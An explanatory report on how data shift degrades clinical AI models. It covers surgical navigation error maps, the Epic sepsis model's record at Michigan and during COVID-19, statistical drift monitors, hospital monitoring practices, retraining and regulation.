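Surgeons also have to be able to read the map while they work. Geshvadi (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery*, argues that a good display of uncertainty could help surgeons trust navigation again. The benefit would come from trusting navigation where it is reliable, since a map that increased their trust everywhere could be harmful.

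Some early evidence suggests that displaying the uncertainty helps. Simpson, Ma and colleagues (2006), in *Using Registration Uncertainty Visualization in a User Study*, asked people to find targets in a simple surgical task. Participants needed fewer attempts and missed fewer targets when the uncertainty was displayed. Geshvadi and Frisken, in *Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization through a game in 3D slicer*, built a game to compare displays quantitatively, so that the comparison doesn't rely only on people's stated preferences. Neither the simple task nor the game reproduces the pressure of a real operation.

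Assis and colleagues want the estimate to also trigger an action, such as an alert or a request for a new image, when reliability falls too low. This would be more useful than a colored overlay that the surgeon has to keep watching.

Commercial systems do not seem to offer error maps yet. Assis and colleagues write that Brainlab's and Medtronic's products rely mainly on rigid or locally limited matching, without deep learning, and mention no error map in either.

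### When the error estimate is itself out of date

An error estimator also learns from old data, and it can fail for the same reasons as the registration it checks. Both of the Salari networks were trained only on ultrasound taken before resection, because the researchers found resection cavities too hard to simulate. Registration is usually worst after resection, so the estimator would be working with unfamiliar images when the surgeon most needed it. All the ultrasound also came from one hospital, and images from another hospital's probe could lead the estimator to rate a good match as bad or, more dangerously, a bad match as good.

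The 200 repeated runs may not reveal this. Suppose the true misalignment is e. The estimate from run k can be written as

êₖ = e + b + εₖ

where b is a mistake common to all the runs and εₖ changes from one run to the next. The standard deviation reflects only εₖ. If the scan is 6 mm off and the network has never learned from images of a cavity, the 200 answers might cluster tightly around 2 mm. The display would then show a small error and a small uncertainty, and both would be wrong. The confidence map for synthetic MRI has the same weakness, since eight versions of an image can agree on the same invention.

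Repeated runs are still useful because their answers sometimes vary more on unfamiliar images. But wide disagreement is a stronger reason for caution than close agreement is for trust. Checking the estimator with another network trained on the same patients' data would not solve the problem.

The surgical team needs a measurement that does not depend on the estimator to expose a mistake shared by the correction and its error map. For example, the surgeon can touch a blood vessel at the brain surface with the pointer and compare its position with the corrected scan. If the map gives an error of 2 mm there and the pointer shows 6 mm, either the map is unreliable at that spot or the tracking is at fault. The estimator compares only the MRI with the ultrasound, so it cannot detect a tracking error that affects the ultrasound. The surgeon can look for such an error by touching bone with the pointer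 and comparing its position with the uncorrected scan. Deeper in the brain, electrical stimulation can test the position of a nerve pathway, and a new MRI can show structures that the pointer cannot reach.

A few good matches would not prove the whole map right, but hospitals could learn more by recording the results of these checks. Suppose a program gives a range that should contain the true error 19 times out of 20, and a hospital checks one landmark in each of 20 operations. If the measured error falls outside the range five times, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a program with accurate ranges would miss five or more times in only about one in 400 such series. The hospital should then stop relying on the map until it finds the cause, which might be a new probe, a different kind of patient or a flaw in the original training.

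The same applies to an AI decision aid that warns users when its predictions may be out of date. If developers trained the warning system on simulated changes, or on past changes at one hospital, it may miss a new kind of change. The absence of a warning is reassuring only if someone regularly compares the predictions with what happened to patients.

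## The Epic sepsis model in the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused an AI system that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because its nurses were getting too many alerts. Hundreds of American hospitals used the system. Doctors and statisticians have since cited the pause as a case of dataset shift, but the model had already done poorly at the hospital before the pandemic, which makes the case less clear.

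### How the model worked

Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model was trained on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplied items from the patient's record by fixed weights, added the results and converted the sum into a score from 0 to 100.

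*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Michigan used the Epic sepsis model. The software calculated a new score for each patient every 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached 6. A hospital committee had chosen that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. None of the training data came from Michigan.

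Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained the score as the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. On that reading, even if the model were perfectly calibrated, about 94 of every 100 alerts at the threshold score of 6 would be false alarms. Hospitals accept many false alarms because sepsis kills quickly and early treatment saves lives.

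### More alerts from fewer patients

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Singh and others called the alerts spurious and blamed a change in the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

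In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the rise in alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

| Week beginning | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
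|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the third week after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients than in the third week before it, but 43 percent more sepsis alerts. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. This share generally rose at larger hospitals, while the change varied more at smaller ones.

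The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and they offer another explanation for the larger share. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. More than a quarter of the people hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, and a good warning system should issue alerts for such patients.

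Cancellations alone cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have been a share of only 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who really were at higher risk, from model errors on COVID-19 patients, or from both.

The increase in alerts is consistent with either a fall or a rise in the share that were correct. If 12 percent of the original 953 alerts were correct and remained so, that share would fall to 8 percent if all 410 extra alerts were false, or rise to 38 percent if they were all correct. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) cites the increase as a sign that the model's performance had deteriorated, but the 24-hospital study does not provide enough evidence for that conclusion.

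Sicker patients and a less accurate model can both be part of the explanation, however. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that suddenly filled with such patients might therefore have had more justified alerts and a less accurate model at the same time.

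Pausing the alerts was still defensible. Nurses have limited time, so even correct alerts can do harm if there are too many to answer. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, and those responses might not suit a patient with COVID-19. The hospital did not have to find the cause before pausing the alerts, as with the FDA's stop rule for navigation systems.

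### Poor accuracy before the pandemic

A Michigan team that included Singh had tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases at the hospital's threshold. It still triggered alerts in 18 percent of all stays. (The 9 percent in the later study is lower partly because that study counted patients on a single day, not over a whole stay.) Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

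Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation of the gap, which is that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize and when they would recognize them.

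Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also removed scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data clinicians generated by acting on their own suspicions.

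Epic disputed the criticism in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, arguing that a higher threshold would suit nurses and attending physicians because it would reduce false positives. But the model already missed 67 percent of cases, and a higher threshold would also have made it miss more. Changing the threshold would not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUROC would stay the same.

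Better evidence in the model's favor comes from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. When emergency staff there had access to Epic's sepsis warnings, patients received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of the hospital than patients who received usual care. An early warning may be more useful in an emergency department, where staff have just met the patient, than on a ward where doctors are already treating the infection.

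COVID-19 cannot explain the poor results at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's age might explain part of them, since its training data were already several years old. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on the same kinds of input as Epic's model, using a public collection of hospital records, and its AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. Their replica was a different mathematical type, so Epic's own model may not have declined by the same amount. The faulty definition of onset, by contrast, was part of Epic's model from the start, and the drop from 0.87 to 0.47 suggests that it greatly harmed the model's performance.

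The model fit Michigan poorly before the pandemic and may have fit it worse in April 2020. A surgeon can distinguish an initial error from a later one by touching the same landmark before and after opening the dura. Michigan had a pre-pandemic measurement of its sepsis model's performance but published no comparable one for the spring of 2020. The data Kamran and colleagues used include those months, but a few bad weeks would hardly change an average over more than two years.

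### Who noticed

Nurses noticed the problem in 2020 because of the volume of alerts. None of the published accounts mentions a warning from the software that patients no longer resembled those in its training data. Scores and alerts kept appearing in the usual form. The hospital could act on the nurses' reports because it already had a committee authorized to switch a model off.

Three to four weeks may seem slow, but a weekly count of alerts would not have been much faster. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had stayed between 9 and 10 percent for eight weeks before the first case. It reached 15 percent only in the week that began 14 days afterward, and Michigan stopped the alerts within about a week of that week's end. (Michigan's own figures may have differed from the average.)

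The nurses could detect this change because it made the model send more alerts. If COVID-19 had instead lowered the scores of patients with sepsis, the model would have sent fewer alerts, and nobody would have complained about the missing ones. The sepsis cases that the model missed before the pandemic also triggered no alerts. Researchers found them by comparing old scores with patients' records and published the result in June 2021, two and a half years after the first of those patients entered the hospital.

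### The revised model

Michigan's pause was temporary. Singh still spoke of the threshold of 6 as current when the 24-hospital study came out in late 2021. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model triggered live alerts at Michigan until version 2 replaced it in November 2024.

Epic had started work on version 2 in February 2021, before the critical validation appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. It also uses a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), an Epic spokesperson pointed out that this definition did not exist when the company developed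 its first model. Because the definition had changed, even a model that perfectly reproduced the old labels would have needed replacing.

The 2026 validation covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the health system, and version 2 between 0.82 and 0.92. Both versions scored the same patients over the same period, so the gain must come from the model. Although all four systems had already adjusted version 2 to their own patients, the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital's threshold could be badly wrong for another.

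These results may overstate the new model's performance because its alerts were live, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. Two other evaluations avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. For Sepsis-3, excluding scores recorded after the order for antibiotics or a blood culture did not lower the AUROC. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2 therefore still depends somewhat on clinicians' suspicions, but far less than version 1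 seems to have at Michigan.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. They first took one score per hospital stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients who never developed it, in the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. They then judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to a ward nurse's experience, since the nurse has to respond to an alert without knowing how the stay will end.

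In August 2025, four years after the Michigan validation was published, more than 100 health care organizations still used version 1, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether version 2 lost accuracy over time. They had trained it on patients from the first five months of 2023, and they detected no drift in its weekly AUROC from mid-March to the end of August 2024. This is reassuring about ordinary aging over a year or so, but no new disease on the scale of COVID-19 arrived in those months, so the study does not show how version 2 would respond to one.

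## Automatic monitors for changed data in hospitals

Michigan's nurses noticed the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 because they had to answer them. A drift monitor is software that could detect such a change automatically. It compares a deployed model's current data or outputs with those from a reference period and raises an alert when they differ. Most drift monitors don't need ground truth, so they can work before the hospital knows which patients fell ill or died. But without ground truth, they can't directly measure whether the model has become less accurate.

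### How a drift monitor works

The hospital first chooses a reference period in which the model worked well. The monitor then compares a recent window, such as the past week, with that period. For a single yes-or-no item, a simple statistical test is enough. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients (30 percent) had a fever in the reference period and 76 of 200 (38 percent) had one this week. If the underlying fever rate had not changed, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 26 times in 1,000 (a p-value of 0.026). The monitor would raise an alarm if its threshold were set at 0.05, but not if it were set at 0.01.

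An X-ray has too many pixels to test one by one, so the monitor first reduces each image to a short list of numbers. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) made two such lists for each chest X-ray. One contained 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images. The other contained the AI model's own scores for 14 findings. Their most sensitive monitor usually combined both lists.

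To compare two groups of such lists, many researchers use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function φ turns each list x into a longer one that also reflects the spread of the numbers and how they vary together. The computer then compares the averages:

MMD² = ‖ average φ(x) in the reference period − average φ(x) in the recent window ‖²

If half the patients' readings rose and the other half fell by the same amount, the plain averages would stay the same, but the MMD could still reveal the change.

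A permutation test then shows whether the MMD is unusually large. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) pooled 200 reference images with 200 newer ones, divided them at random into two groups 999 times, and recalculated the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than all 999 from the random splits, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

### False alarms from repeated testing

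A monitor that tests many items separately raises false alarms even when nothing has changed. Suppose a model has 50 inputs and the monitor tests each one every day with a significance threshold of 0.05. It will raise 2.5 false alarms a day on average, or more than 900 a year. If the inputs vary independently, only about 8 percent of days will pass without a false alarm.

Dividing the threshold by 50, to 0.001, reduces this to about 18 false alarms a year but makes the monitor less sensitive. In the fever example, 84 of the 200 patients would need to have a fever to trigger an alarm, instead of 75. A single test of all the inputs together, such as the MMD, avoids multiplying the alarms by 50, but running it every day at a threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 18 false alarms a year.

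Another type of monitor keeps a running total, so that a small but lasting change eventually triggers an alarm. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested one on two commercial AI programs that read chest X-rays. For each finding, such as a mass, the monitor estimated the probability p that the program would report it in a patient of that age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, it can add this score to the total after every scan:

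score = y ln 2 − ln(1 + p)

Here y is 1 if the program reports the finding and 0 if it does not. If p is 10 percent, each positive result adds about 0.60 to the total and each negative one subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to rise if the program reports the finding in more than about 14 percent of such scans.

The FAMOS team set each chart's limit to give it about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm during the study, but did not correct for the number of charts. The monitor used separate charts for increases and decreases in 20 findings, so about two false alarms would be normal. It signaled drift four times across the two programs, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of these signals may be due to chance.

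### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore and colleagues tested their monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, leaving 30 days between the two. When too few patients came in, the researchers waited until they had enough images. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The AI model's AUROC, averaged over its findings, hardly changed.

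Some errors may not show up in the steady AUROC. In simulated changes to the mix of hospital sites, overall scores moved by less than 3 percent, while scores for individual findings could move more. Software also extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, and a new disease might change how radiologists write them. Still, the monitor's alarm meant that the patients had changed and that staff might need to test the model again, not that the model had become much worse overall.

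Such a warning can help even a hospital that regularly checks accuracy. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of men and 75 percent of women, and staff check it each month on 90 men and 10 women because most patients are men. They will measure 93 percent accuracy. If the patients become 90 percent women, the true accuracy falls to 77 percent, but the monthly check will still show 93 percent until someone changes the sample.

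The monitors were much more sensitive to some changes than others. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined monitor detected the change when the researchers replaced 5 percent of the newer images with images of adults aged 18 to 35. For patients aged 65 and over, they had to replace 30 percent. Changes were also harder to detect with fewer images. The monitor detected an increase in men at 40 percent replacement with 4,000 images, but with 500 it didn't detect one even at 50 percent. COVID-19 must have changed the images more than the increase in men did, since 500 images were enough to detect it. A small hospital could need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays, and by then a warning might be too late.

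A change can also involve a group that the records don't identify. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Developers might test it on images from many clinics, but hospitals might then use it mostly in clinics with poorer cameras. If the records don't include image quality, a monitor that tracks only recorded patient details could miss the change.

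### Changes that harm the model

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in data that made a model worse. Their model used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in the hospital within two weeks. A monitor applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs.

Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but did worse when trained at community hospitals and used at academic ones. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage, without causing a detectable shift in the data. Another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, which did cause a detectable shift, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A hospital that watched only for new equipment would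 have missed this change, because it came from doctors' ordering habits.

The length of the window also mattered. The monitor detected no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period, but it detected one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. However, a short window contains fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier patients at two German hospitals and tested them on later ones. The hospitals' records covered about 370,000 cases. The AUROC did not change significantly between years, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic as they had with Epic's sepsis model.

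One possible reason is that the German models learned from each hospital's own patients and left out items that usually appear only after doctors suspect the disease. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company, so an independent test would be valuable.

Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If a better treatment halved every patient's risk, the ranking would stay the same, but every predicted risk would be twice as high as it should be. The researchers estimated that the shifts were too small to make the models less useful for decisions.

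In Munich, the same pandemic coincided with a clear decline in model performance. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, built 269 models to predict deaths after surgery. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 for patients treated from January to March 2020 to 0.87 for those treated in April and May. Many inputs had changed significantly, but the death rate remained about 1 percent, so the later group of 2,251 patients included only about 22 deaths. Testing 269 models on the same few deaths does not make the estimate much more certain, and the true decline could have been considerably smaller or larger.

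How often a monitor raises an alarm also depends on what it tracks. Badea and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and gave them to two AI models. A monitor of the models' internal features raised an alarm in 97 percent of the tests, compared with 52 percent for a monitor of their outputs. In six other tests, the researchers changed the internal features without changing any output, so the change could not have harmed any prediction. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none.

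Changes in the output probabilities best indicated how much the accuracy of those probabilities had worsened, but a measure based on internal features gave the best estimates of the loss in AUROC. A hospital therefore should not assume that monitoring outputs is enough, and needs to decide which kind of error matters most before choosing a monitor.

### Monitors in live use

Most of these studies replayed old records, but *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes live monitoring of 17 programs that Mayo Clinic developed for its own radiology departments. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Each week, staff look for changes in patients' characteristics and scanner settings, using statistical tests where appropriate. The system also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its earlier range. These alerts resemble a surgeon's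 check after draping because both follow an event known to cause errors.

Some of the most useful warnings came from counting how often each program ran. The weekly count fell to zero for two programs. One, which maps nerve fibers in the brain, stopped because someone had changed the description attached to the MRI images, so the computer no longer sent them to the program. Staff ran it by hand until they had updated the rules for sending images. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiation treatment, stopped after a change to the hospital's computer systems. Mayo withdrew it because another model was already available for the task.

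Counting failures can also show how much they slow down work. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed, and specialists then had to do the work from scratch. Their median time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

FAMOS has not yet had a comparable live test. Luis and colleagues ran old X-rays from two British National Health Service trusts through the system to simulate everyday use. Of 898 images at one site, it flagged 78 as unusual, and about 90 percent of those had a quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The platform deleted the other site's monitoring data after 30 days. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

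*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's monitoring plans, which cover whether the software is running properly, whether its predictions remain accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each plan lists the measurements, the dates for reviewing them, the person responsible and the action to take if the measurements change.

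A hospital can also show users how recently it tested a model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that requires every model to have a label with its intended use, known weaknesses and the date of its last revalidation. Without the label, doctors can't see the model's results. Doctors can also rate any result, and a bad rating opens a list of possible reasons. The revalidation date is useful, but like the age of a brain scan, it doesn't show how much has changed since.

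### Confidence scores when the data change

Many models give a probability with each answer, but it may not reliably fall when the model receives unfamiliar data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on data that differed from their training data and found that their confidence scores generally became less reliable as the difference grew.

More recent results show that changed data doesn't always make a model's confidence less reliable. Badea and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often the finding is present. If a model gives 100 scans an 80 percent chance of showing fluid around the lungs, and 60 of them do, the gap is 20 percentage points. Calibration error increased in 38 of 60 tests with altered images but decreased in the other 22. Blurring an image might, for example, lower the scores of an overconfident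 model. Doctors therefore can't correct for a shift by trusting every score a little less.

A separate group of models can provide another estimate of confidence. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for programs that look for bleeding in the brain. Five other models, each with a different design, examine the same scan, and the radiologist sees how many agree with the main program. The method doesn't need access to the main program's code, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

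The benefits of the warnings outweighed their drawbacks when the main program reported a bleed, but when it reported no bleed, their value depended on how common bleeding was. Suppose the program reports no bleed on 1,000 scans, and the warning system flags 60 percent of its mistakes and 10 percent of its correct answers. If 50 of those scans contain a bleed, the system catches 30 of them and raises 95 false alarms. If only 5 do, it catches 3 and raises about 100 false alarms.

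The models may agree closely only because they all make the same mistake, as can also happen with repeated runs of an error estimator in surgery. Fang and colleagues also found that performance differed across sex, age and racial groups. They think this probably reflects gaps in the training data or differences between the training and test patients.

### What to do after an alarm

The hospital first needs to find the cause, because retraining is often the wrong remedy. Mayo's nerve-fiber program needed a new rule for sending images, and retraining would not have helped. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate thresholds for investigating a model and for suspending it. If safety is at risk, the hospital can stop using the model while it investigates, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Staff should also keep the model's previous version so they can restore it if an update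 goes wrong.

If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration may be enough. A hospital may also be able to change the threshold for an alert, although *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* notes that local recalibration depends on whether the product supports it and the law allows it.

Retraining often helps when medicine changes gradually. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Retraining made a larger difference to calibration. The study's main measure of calibration error rose from 2.73 to 10.6 without retraining, but fell from 2.47 to 1.78 with weekly retraining.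 Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly.

Updating more often than every six months did not help in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, either. Over six simulated years, the average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months.

The same simulation shows why a hospital shouldn't rely only on the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. The model that was never retrained had a slightly higher AUROC in the six later years than on its training data (0.875 compared with 0.860), but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Those errors would have misled a hospital that used the model to plan its staffing.

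Some researchers have tried to avoid retraining by making models more robust. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. A sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 had an AUROC up to 0.090 lower on patients from 2017 to 2019. Methods designed to find patterns that remain stable over time gave little or no improvement over ordinary training on the same years. Models trained on more recent patients mostly did better.

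Recent data can't prepare a model for a sudden event that hasn't happened yet. In Munich, Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried training models on only the last half of 2019, giving older patients less weight, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these methods prevented the decline in spring 2020.

Another option is to update the model only when a monitor detects a shift. Subasri and colleagues found that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over a model that was never updated during the pandemic, but this number is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the old model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. Its reported scores for major groups of diseases were between 0.75 and 0.87. The figure may be a misprint, and hospitals should not base decisions on it.

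Updating also has risks. When Subasri and colleagues trained their model for too long on recent patients, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones. Adding data from community hospitals made it perform worse at academic hospitals. A model can distort its own future training data. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient stays well, the original warning signs may look harmless in the new records. A hospital should therefore test an updated model on patients it was not trained on before replacing the old one.

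### Rules on monitoring and updates

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve some changes to a model in advance by submitting what the agency's December 2024 guidance calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan could cover retraining on data from new patients, provided the model still serves the same purpose.

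The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and review information about a device's performance throughout its life. The AI Act of 2024 places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. It also allows changes that the provider specified when the system was first assessed.

These rules leave much of the technical work to manufacturers and hospitals. Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. That flexibility is reasonable, since the best test for a sepsis model may not suit an X-ray program, but it also lets manufacturers and hospitals do very little. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues,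 2025) cites a review that found that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

It is also often unclear who should monitor a model, a problem that the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* examines. The manufacturer knows how the model works, but the hospital has the patients' records and is usually the first to know about a new scanner or blood test. Fang and colleagues want regulators to consider making manufacturers supply monitoring tools with their products. A hospital would still need someone with the time to answer the alarms and the authority to switch the model off.

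## Why changed data alone cannot show that a model is wrong

Most drift monitors work without data on what later happened to the patients. Better statistics cannot make up for this, because two hospitals can have identical records and very different outcomes.

### Two hospitals with the same records

Suppose two hospitals each admit 1,000 patients a month, 200 of whom have a high level of a certain blood marker. At both hospitals, a model predicts a 30 percent risk of death for those 200 patients and a 5 percent risk for everyone else. At hospital A these risks are still correct, so 60 of the 200 die, along with 40 of the other 800. Hospital B has started giving all its high-marker patients a new drug that lowers their risk to 5 percent, so 10 of the 200 die, along with 40 of the other 800.

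The model's AUROC is 0.72 at hospital A and 0.5 at hospital B, where the marker no longer predicts who dies. But staff measure the marker on admission, before anyone gets the drug, so the records and the model's scores are the same at both hospitals. A monitor that uses only this information must give the same answer for both, so it either raises a false alarm at hospital A or misses the failure at hospital B.

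Recording the drug would show that treatment had changed, but not whether the drug worked. Outcomes would quickly show whether it did. If patients with a high marker still had a 30 percent risk of death, the chance of at most one death among 20 of them would be less than 1 in 100.

The records can also change a lot while the predictions stay accurate. Suppose hospital A starts taking patients from a neighboring clinic, and the number with a high marker doubles to 400. A monitor would almost certainly raise an alarm. But if 30 percent of these patients die, as before, the model predicts 150 deaths and about 150 occur. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* cites work by Walker and colleagues, who found that large changes in medical coding and practice did not necessarily ruin the performance of models that predict suicide attempts.

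### What mathematicians have proved

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no rule can do in a new setting:

new error ≤ old error + difference in records + difference in outcomes

The difference in outcomes is the average gap in true risk between patients with the same record in different settings. Suppose both hospitals issue an alert for every patient with a high marker, and an error is either an alert for a patient who survives or no alert for a patient who dies. Of 1,000 patients at hospital A, 140 survive after an alert and 40 die without one, so the error rate is 18 percent. The records at hospital B are no different, so the middle term is zero. The true risk differs by 25 percentage points for a fifth of the patients, which adds 5 percentage points. The limit is therefore 23 percent, which is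 also hospital B's actual error rate.

A monitor without outcomes can estimate only the difference in records. The strictest measure of that difference is hard to estimate, so the same paper gives a more practical version of the theorem. This version measures the difference by how well a classifier can tell old records from new ones, and it replaces the last term with the lowest combined error that any single rule of the chosen type could have across the two settings. It assumes random samples and rules of limited complexity. The last term still depends on outcomes in the new setting, so researchers usually have to assume that it is small, which is doubtful at hospital B because of the new drug.

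The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. A large difference in records allows for a large error but does not mean there is one, as the patients from the neighboring clinic show.

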